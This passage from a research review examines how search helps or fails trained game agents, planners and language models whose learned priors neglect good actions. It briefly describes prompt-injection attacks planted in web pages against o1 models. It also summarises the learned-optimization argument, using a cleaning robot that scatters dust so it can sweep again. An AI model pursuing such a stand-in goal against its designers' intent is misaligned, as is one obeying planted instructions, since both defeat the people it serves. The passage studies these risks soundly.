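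Two further results suggest that steering does more than encourage aggressive moves. Three of the four safety-related features worked better than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. When Sandmann and colleagues steered near the start of the network instead, the solution's probability changed little in the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement in its odds came in the last layer, as expected if steering mainly weakened a late override.

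The Stockfish formulas are human-made proxies for safety, and the network may use concepts that don't match them. The test also scores only the position immediately after a move, so it doesn't capture any improvement in king safety that a sacrifice brings a few turns later. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests on only one network and don't explain in detail how it produces the override.

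A case study of a newer Leela network offers limited independent support. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where a queen move gives immediate checkmate. The network assigns that move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. By changing features inside the network, they traced the error to an overweighting of defence around one pawn. But this is a single position, and the pawn capture gives check, so the error doesn't fit a simple preference for quiet moves.

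### How search recovers the solution

Leela's policy learns to copy searches, yet it drops solutions that the training search finds. As described earlier, that search solved nearly all the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. The final policy gives the correct move a median probability of only 15.9 percent. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the policy target would have pushed the network strongly towards the solution.

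They also ran Leela with its normal playing settings. One version used the final policy as its prior and the other used the policy read from the second-to-last layer, with the same value head in both. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each version played the correct first move. A node is a position added to the search tree, and with one node the program plays the policy's top choice.

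| Nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, second-to-last layer | Solved, final layer | Solved, second-to-last layer |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

Search recovers nearly all the forgotten puzzles, but with the final layer's policy it needs roughly two to three times as many nodes to reach the same success rate, an estimate interpolated between the rows. On solved puzzles, the final layer helps, though its advantage is already small at 8 nodes.

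How the puzzles were selected explains part of these differences. By definition, the final policy's top choice is wrong in every forgotten puzzle and right in every solved one, so the first collection favours the earlier layer and the second favours the final one. Across both collections, the final policy solves more puzzles with one node (73 percent against 68), but the earlier policy solves more with 8 (92 percent against 88). As with AlphaGo's two policy networks, the policy that plays better without search isn't always the better one to guide it. But this mix of hard puzzles is far from typical chess, and the final layer adds about 600 Elo points in full games without search.

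### Missing links and overruled links

A policy can therefore neglect a move in two ways. The network may never connect the move to the result that makes it good, or it may compute that connection and still play another move. Similarly, the driver who turns left at the petrol station might not know that the roadworks have ended, or she might know and still turn left because the other road feels risky.

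Even when the network's look-ahead is overruled, it can still reduce the search needed to reach the winning move by keeping that move's prior from falling even lower. In the queen example, look-ahead raises the prior from about 1.0 to 5.8 percent. With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, the simple formula for a first visit predicts that search will first try the move after about 180 visits at the lower prior and about five at the higher one.

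The first visit is then enough, because the value head rates the position as winning as soon as the capture is on the board. Accurate values matter more here than the hidden calculation. In the few forgotten puzzles that the training search failed to solve, the value head was usually wrong, even though an earlier layer had found the solution. Conversely, a search could quickly find a move whose purpose the policy had never computed, if it visited the move and the value head rated it correctly. KataGo's cyclic positions take much more search to correct because the values are wrong too.

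Sandmann and colleagues didn't run these searches on puzzles that no layer had solved. Their results show that a little search can recover an overruled solution when the values are sound, but not how much more search it would take to find a solution that no layer had found.

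## Planning with an old policy after the environment changes

A policy can also learn the right action and then go out of date when the world changes and that action no longer leads where it used to. Suppose the roadworks move, and the driver who turns left at the petrol station gets an accurate new map. She still wants to reach work, and the map contains everything she needs to find the new route. If she plans her journey with it and still turns left into the roadworks, her mistake wasn't caused by an error in the map.

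Researchers have set up the same situation for programs by training a network in one environment, changing the environment, and giving the search an accurate simulator of the new version. Because the goal stays the same and no information is missing, this directly tests whether search can work out how to reach the goal when the old way no longer works.

### Mazes with the gaps moved

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, ran this test on 8-by-8 grid mazes. The program starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the maze, each with one gap. In training, one gap was on the left and the other on the right. For the tests, Tamassia and Böhmer either moved one gap so that both were on the same side, or swapped the two sides. Reaching the goal scores 0.95 to the power of the number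 of steps, so a 14-step route, the shortest conceivable, scores about 0.49. Bumping into a wall uses up a step but carries no other penalty.

The network's only input is the program's position, so it gives the same priors and values in the new maze as in the old one, even though the gaps have moved. Only the simulator is up to date. This makes the test clean but harsh, since a network that received the walls as input might have adjusted its output.

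The results are averages over ten trained networks with ten test runs each. When the gaps swapped sides, standard AlphaZero scored poorly and barely improved with a larger search budget, even though Tamassia and Böhmer had tuned its exploration constant on the test mazes. Replacing PUCT with UCT, which ignores the prior, helped in some mazes where only one gap had moved, but not nearly enough. The search still used the old value network to score positions, and those scores kept leading it to the blocked path.

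Hitting a wall corrects an inflated value very slowly. Unlike a refuted move in chess, a blocked path in these mazes never returns a loss. The program stays on the same square, which the network still rates highly, so the estimate falls only because of the discount for the lost step. At 5 percent per step, it takes 14 bumps in a row to halve the value. The search can also waste steps by moving away and back, and its tree stores every sequence of moves separately, even when several end on the same square. As a result, the tree contains a great many sequences that lead nowhere but have nearly the same estimated value.

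### Forcing the search off the old route

Tamassia and Böhmer's remedy, Extra-Deep Planning, changes only the search, not the network. It sets the exploration constant to zero, which removes the prior from the selection formula. The search then always follows the move with the highest average value and quickly gets deep into the maze. After each real move, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant instead of starting again. It also forbids any move that returns to a square already visited on the same simulated path, so the search rules out moving into a wall after trying it once.

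This version came close to optimal play in all the test mazes, even with small budgets. Tamassia and Böhmer then undid one change at a time in the mazes with swapped gaps. Restoring exploration lowered the score mostly at small budgets. Building a new tree at every move lowered it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Allowing loops brought the score close to zero at every budget they tried.

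To see why, they ran a search of 512 nodes from a square partway through one of these mazes. With loops allowed, the search kept planning towards the right-hand corner and never got past the wall. With loops forbidden, it found the goal several times and spent most of its remaining effort there. The failed search had enough computation, since the maze has only 64 squares and a simple search that ignored the network and never revisited a square would have found the shortest route long before 512 nodes.

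The small size of the maze also limits the result, which shows how an old value network can trap a search but not how often this would happen in a problem large enough to need a network. The mazes are deterministic and change once, before the test begins. The most important part of the remedy wouldn't carry over to Go, where positions rarely repeat.

### A brick in a new place

A similar failure occurs in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022), a two-player game in which the players try to get four in a row on a 7-by-7 board with one blocked square, called the brick. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is. Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre, after which its policy network won every game as first player without search.

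They then moved the brick one square diagonally. AlphaZero, still using the old network, played first against a minimax program with a handwritten scoring formula. It lost all 100 games without search, all 100 with 100 simulations per move and all 100 with 1,000. Plain Monte Carlo tree search did better in this position without a network, winning 9 games out of 100 with 1,000 simulations per move and 51 out of 100 with 10,000.

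But a single brick position is a narrow test, and more search helped a great deal on average. The table gives AlphaZero's wins in 490 games, ten for each possible position of the brick:

| Brick positions used in training | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|--|--|--|
| One | 139 | 364 |
| Two | 306 | 415 |
| Three | 443 | 483 |

Training with two extra brick positions raised the number of wins more than searching ten times as much did. Unlike the maze network, this network received the obstacle's position as an input. But when training used only one brick position, that input never changed, so training didn't require the network to learn what a brick does.

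### Keeping old values out of the tree

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, use the old network's knowledge without letting it direct the search. They run a plain Monte Carlo tree search in the updated simulator, then choose the action a with the highest

α Q(a) + (1 − α) G(a)

where Q(a) is the action's value according to the old network, G(a) is its average result in the new search, and α is between 0 and 1. An old value can still tip the final decision, but it can't stop the search from examining an action.

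Pettet and colleagues prove that the method picks the best action if αε + (1 − α)δ is at most half the gap in value between the best action and the second best. Here α is the weight given to the old values, ε is the largest error in those values, and δ is the largest error in the search's estimates. If the gap is 0.2, the old values are off by up to 0.3, and the search is off by up to 0.05, the guarantee holds for any α up to 0.2. In practice, they choose α by running short searches with several settings in the new simulator.

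Their tests include Frozen Lake, where a program crosses a grid without falling into holes, and cart-pole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. Higher scores are better:

| Change after training | Old network alone | Plain search | AlphaZero | Combined method |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Frozen Lake: two thirds of moves slip sideways, instead of none | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cart-pole: gravity of 50 instead of 9.8 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
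| Cart-pole: pole mass of 1.3 kg instead of 0.1 | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |

On the ice, AlphaZero did no better than an old network without search, while plain search, which used nothing learned on the old lake, did well. The old route presumably passes close to holes, which is safe only when every step goes in the intended direction. Oddly, plain search scored higher here than on less slippery ice (0.56), so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

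AlphaZero did much better on cart-pole. Its search made good use of an old network under stronger gravity, and with the heavier pole it beat the combined method, which scored the same as plain search. Pushing the cart in the direction the pole is leaning probably remains sensible under both changes, so the old policy was still partly right.

Retraining would fix the old network, but updating AlphaZero's network took 31,800 seconds, or nearly nine hours, while running the combined method with 100 search iterations took 49 seconds. A program that has to act before retraining finishes depends on its search.

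### Where search helps a trained program

When the environment stays the same, a trained program may gain little from searching at test time. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero, which searches in a learned model instead of a true simulator, on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and 9x9 Go. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7 percent of full MuZero's performance. Using deeper search to produce training targets raised this to 68.5 percent, and also using it to choose actions during training raised it to 90.3 percent. Search at test time added only the remaining tenth, although it was crucial in Go and in one of the robot tasks.

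*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets this kind of finding as a sign that the policy may already have learned what a search would find. If so, searching again is mostly redundant until the environment changes.

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, then tested it on new ones. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. Search in the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would achieve. So an accurate model wasn't enough in this larger, partly random game either.

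*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found more benefit from planning when training was varied. The researchers trained programs on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels. MuZero scored 0.50, compared with 0.36 for a similar program without a model. But most of the difference came from learning a model, since a version that learned a model but didn't plan with it scored 0.45. Training the model to predict more of what happens on screen raised MuZero's score to as much as 0.64.

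MuZero did much worse when the goal changed. After training on ten robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on those tasks and 26.5 percent of the time on new ones. Planning still helped, since the program without a model succeeded only 6.8 percent of the time on the new tasks.

### How a narrow prior protects the search

Removing the prior can make performance much worse, even though the prior seemed harmful in the experiments so far. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In the puzzle game Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try every available action once, yet the program did much worse than the policy did without search. The value network was the only learned part still in use, and it seems to have been badly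 wrong about positions that the policy rarely reaches. Following the prior keeps the search away from most of these positions.

A learned model of the environment has the same weakness. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) measured how well MuZero's model predicts the rewards from different sequences of actions in cart-pole, a lunar landing task and the video game Breakout. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This is unsurprising, because the model learned from games in which MuZero chose the actions.

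He and colleagues then compared searches with and without the prior. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the learned model so that the network's errors wouldn't affect the results. Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in lunar landing and Breakout. With it, search improved on the raw policy in cart-pole and lunar landing, though by less than search in the true simulator. In cart-pole, they confirmed that the prior led the search to sequences the model predicted more accurately.

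One good reason to keep a prior narrow is that a search for the highest predicted value tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates, and the prior limits how many of these the search can reach. Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that drift to unfamiliar actions, where small prediction errors accumulate, and retrains the model on the planner's own trajectories. *Back on Track* (2026) instead keeps the search close to the existing policy's action, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the model's error on the first actions a planner considers by its error on the training data plus a penalty that grows as the planner's proposals depart from that data.

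A prior also lets a planner search much less. *PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) added a learned prior to a planner on four simulated control tasks and left its world model unchanged. With the prior and 32 candidate plans per round, the planner's success rate was 8 to 35 percentage points higher on every task than with 128 candidates and no prior. Carrying out the prior's suggestion without search did worse than combining the two.

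This protection has a drawback, however. He et al. found that models from early in training often gave inaccurate values for the better policies that MuZero learned later. If a model underestimates a good policy, searching deeper in that model won't correct the error. The protection also depends on the model predicting familiar actions well, which it may stop doing after the environment changes. A model trained on hundreds of successful trips through a gap will probably predict another success after someone has bricked up the gap, and a narrow prior will keep the search there.

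The defence also does not apply to AlphaZero's failures in Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes, where the simulator was correct. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and budget would avoid it. By that standard, the maze failures are search errors, because Extra-Deep Planning avoided them with the same network and simulator. Search errors may be common in learned models too. When the researchers changed only how the planner sampled its actions, to match the rhythm of the training data, it succeeded more often in all nine settings.

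If the model is wrong, more search may not help. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict what happens when a robot pushes a block, then used it to choose between pushes. They scored the choices by regret, where 0 is the best available push and 1 is the average for a random one. When 5 percent of the training clips departed from the robot's usual action, considering 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5 percent did, regret levelled off at about 0.75 after 16 candidates. Adding 300 clips of the neglected actions and retraining the model cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

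## Language-model reasoning as search guided by a prior

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its network produces. When the model works through a problem in writing before answering, these probabilities act as a policy prior because they determine which steps it is likely to try. A proof checker, a set of software tests, a learned reward or the model's own judgement takes the place of the value network. The simplest search method is to have the model attempt the problem many times and keep the best result.

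Unlike a Go program, which knows exactly which position each move leads to, a language model usually has no simulator. The same network proposes a step and judges whether it follows from the previous one, much as MuZero searches in a model it has learned. But a language model can also write down a premise and question it, run code or look something up. Users can't warn KataGo about large loops in the middle of a game, but they can tell a language model to consider an option it has neglected, which may raise that option's probability from almost nothing to near certainty.

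The written steps also don't always determine the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how cutting a model's reasoning short changes its answer, and concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning. A model may therefore write what looks like a search but still give its first guess.

### What an unlikely solution costs

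If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | For 63% | For 95% |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.01 | 70 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 690 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to p, so it rises less steeply as p falls than the number of simulations PUCT needs before it first visits an action, which grows with the inverse square of the prior.

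Low probabilities multiply along a chain of reasoning. If a solution needs four steps and the model has a 10 percent chance of producing each one, it takes 10,000 full attempts on average to produce the solution. If something can check each step as the model writes it, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 40 in all. Much of the benefit of search therefore depends on being able to check partial solutions.

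The search also needs a way to identify the correct answer. If only one of 10,000 attempts is correct, a checker that wrongly accepts one in a thousand bad answers will pass about ten of them along with the correct one. Choosing the most common answer, another popular method, would discard a correct answer that appears only once.

Repeated attempts can't replace information the model lacks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The model has to find out who the director is before it can look up their nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts don't help unless it happens to know or guess the missing fact.

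### Do trained models solve anything new?

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The policy learns from what its own search finds, as in AlphaZero's training loop.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this lets a model solve new problems. They compared models before this training (base models) and after it on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows one run with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on problems held back from training:

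| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|--|--|--|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

One objection is that a model given many attempts could guess the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to match the base model's variety, didn't close the gap.

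Yue and colleagues call the prior a "double-edged sword". AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but a language model choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a correct solution, so it needs a prior to earn any reward. The prior also keeps most of the model's attempts close to what it already does. Their results are good evidence about the models they tested, but they left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

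Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a language model can solve. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, and report that it solved some problems the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, is more cautious. It finds that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while causing it to lose access to other correct solutions.

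*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models on 115 problems that their base model had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the first version solved nine problems (7.8 percent) and the second solved eleven (9.6 percent). Some of these successes may be luck. If the base model had a one in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 1,024 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, and would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024.

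Models of this general size can learn to solve many of these problems. After training on a stronger model's written solutions, two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 59 and 66 percent of the problems that their base models had failed. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main difficulty may be finding good solutions to learn from.

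ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted progress by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. This increase raises the chance of seeing a solution with a probability of 0.001 at least once from 1.6 to 40 percent. At least part of ProRL's plateau therefore reflected too little exploration.

More recent results mostly support Yue and colleagues' findings about standard training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 37.7 to 54.6 percent with one attempt and stayed at 77.4 percent with 64 attempts, while its first calculations became much less varied. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all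 of them within 64 attempts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a standard method had the best results with one attempt but fell below the base model with 512 attempts.

The narrowing also occurs in chess. Miłosz and colleagues found that when nothing preserved the original network's preferences, self-play training cut the probability of playing out a five-move mate to 7 percent of its earlier value.

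### How often training must see a success

Standard training methods compare attempts within a group. For each problem, the model makes G attempts with rewards r of 0 or 1, and each attempt's influence on training is its advantage,

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

The advantage formula adds a tiny constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts and a success probability of 0.0001 per attempt, all 16 fail 99.8 percent of the time.

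Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs. Their puzzles resemble the driver's problem with the roadworks. A key normally opens a chest, though it jams one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If the lock has changed in 5 percent of games, the probability that it has changed in this one is 21 percent after the key fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice. When this decision is tested, the model has only one more try, so it should switch tools after the second failure.

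They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, which let them control how often the models saw the correct switch. Reinforcement learning then had very different effects:

- When the games showed the switch in one of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it.
- When the games showed it in one of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead removed a quarter to a half of the little probability it had, much as AlphaZero's training does with neglected moves.

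The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate from the base model before training. About 35 such groups gave a run a 50 percent chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90 percent chance. At the level where all the runs had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times the training budget, almost exactly as predicted. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50 percent chance.

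These were toy puzzles and models with at most 85 million parameters, so the figure of 35 is unlikely to carry over to large models. But the experiment is strong evidence that a model can be unable to learn a neglected action with one training budget but able to learn it with another.

What the model learned also generalized more widely than what KataGo learned about loops. In almost every run, the model learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none. In one run, the probability of switching for one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the alternative for that obstacle during training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the obstacles share a pattern in the network, so a success with one strengthens the response to all of them.

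### Building solutions the base model almost never produces

Reinforcement learning can do more than make complete solutions more likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on the individual rules of an artificial language, each of which replaces a short string with a single symbol or the reverse. They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right symbol. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed.

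On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid step. It first got better at single steps, then discovered these shortcuts and reused them. Most of its training problems were easy enough to solve with single steps, so it had successes to learn from early on.

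The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used a shortcut that no training problem had required.

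This is the best controlled evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only reweights existing solutions. The length limit makes the effect unusually clear because it rules out the slow methods that the base model can already use. The base model still had to be able to perform the individual steps, and in the artificial language it also needed training in chaining them together. Without that training, reinforcement learning never reliably found the shortcuts.

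Other methods give the model a partial success to build on:

- *Partial credit.* *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) began with programming tasks that the base model never solved, and first rewarded it for each test its program passed. After the reward switched to complete solutions only, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100 percent.
- *A few worked solutions.* Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each of which began with a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5.
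- *Tools.* Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed one search to set up the next, it solved 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. On mathematics without the tool, both solved 84.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a pretrained model improved results both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved its results with one attempt but worsened them with 32.

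*Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, concludes that the pretrained model's knowledge sets "a rigid upper bound". This is plausible for facts and techniques that never appeared in the model's training, but it is too strong if it also covers new combinations of steps the model can already perform, since Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned to produce those reliably.

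### Longer reasoning can help or mislead

A model can also reason for longer within one attempt. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from inputs designed to make them fail. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort on tasks that included arithmetic, following rules and ignoring instructions planted in web pages. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against those attacks.

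The cyclic attack on KataGo is much more resistant to extra search than the attacks on language models were to extra reasoning. One likely reason is that many of the language-model tasks included a clear instruction or a calculation the model could redo, so more reasoning gave it more chances to notice the problem. Longer reasoning helped less reliably when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to think less or reason unproductively.

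*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models, but only when attackers couldn't see or interfere with the reasoning. When the reasoning was exposed, longer reasoning made the models less robust because each extra step was another chance for something to go wrong.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one, the model has to count two pieces of fruit in a question that includes irrelevant probabilities. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but they tended to apply a familiar solution when a question resembled a well-known problem.

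In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, they relied mostly on hours of study, a sensible prior. With more reasoning, some shifted to features that predicted grades less well. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected the problem. Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually hurts performance. The models are also now more than a year old.

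### Self-correction without outside feedback

Asking a model to review its own answers is a weak way to catch its mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to look for problems in its answers to school mathematics questions and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89 percent after two. They also told the weaker GPT-3.5 which of its answers were wrong, so that it revised only those. Its accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent, and most of that gain came from being told which answers to revise.

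More recent models learn to check their work during training, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence of how well they do it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) suggests that even older models without special reasoning training often had the ability but didn't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. On average, the 14 models failed to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3 percent. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, a small change was often enough to recover knowledge that the model didn't use by default.

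A prompt like this can't add knowledge that the network lacks. It also can't show whether the model's new answer is better than the old one, so an outside check is still valuable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides such a check, and in 2026 AI systems produced proofs that go far beyond plausible first guesses. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, calls its solution "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers by almost identical formulas. The proofs establish that the permanent, unlike the determinant,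 cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both companies also provided versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

A proof like this is very strong evidence that deliberation can reach results no first guess would contain. The chance of writing a long, correct proof in one unguided attempt is so small that many independent attempts wouldn't be enough either. The system has to find intermediate results and build on them.

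AI reasoning has also overturned assumptions that experts relied on. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses about how fast any program can solve certain problems. One held that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Vassilevska Williams (2026) explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The model found the refutation even though its training had presumably biased it toward accepting both hypotheses.

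A proof checker lets a search test steps without relying on the network, whereas KataGo has no such check in the middle of a game. The checker accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones regardless of the probability the model assigns them, but the model still has to propose the right step.

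## Whether deliberation can recover the purpose behind a learned habit

In the games and mazes discussed so far, the search had the right goal, but the networks were wrong about how to reach it. Training might also change the goal. An agent first values something only as a means to an end, and training builds that value into its network because valuing the means directly is quicker than working out each time what it leads to. When the means stops serving the end, the agent keeps pursuing it, and extra deliberation may only make the agent better at obtaining the means.

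### Why training would store the means

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early argument for expecting this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained network that searches internally for good plans and ranks them by some standard. Training selects networks by their results, so it doesn't require that standard to match the designers' goal. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that ranks plans by how often it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot does well in training. Once it has the chance, it scatters the dust again so that it can sweep more.

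Hubinger and colleagues describe a stand-in goal as a form of pre-computation. The things that lead to the real goal were already identified during training, so the network can use its limited computation to get them. They compare this to pain, which gives a child a direct reason to avoid stubbing a toe. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The shortcut helps only while the stand-in and the real goal stay fairly reliably connected. It saves more computation in complex environments, and they suggest that penalising slow networks would make stand-in goals more likely.

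The argument is informal and has no experiments to support it. But value networks are supposed to assign value to the means of reaching a goal. Although the rules of chess give no reward for a rook on an open file, a value network rates it highly because such positions tend to be won. This becomes a problem when the means no longer leads to the goal but the network still values it.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. Direct optimisation works out an answer for the situation at hand, as a tree search does. Amortised optimisation uses many solved cases to learn a function that maps situations to answers. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while an amortised one can only generalise from its training. AlphaGo combines the two, so an outdated judgement can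 carry over from its amortised part to its direct part.

### Agents that collect too many keys

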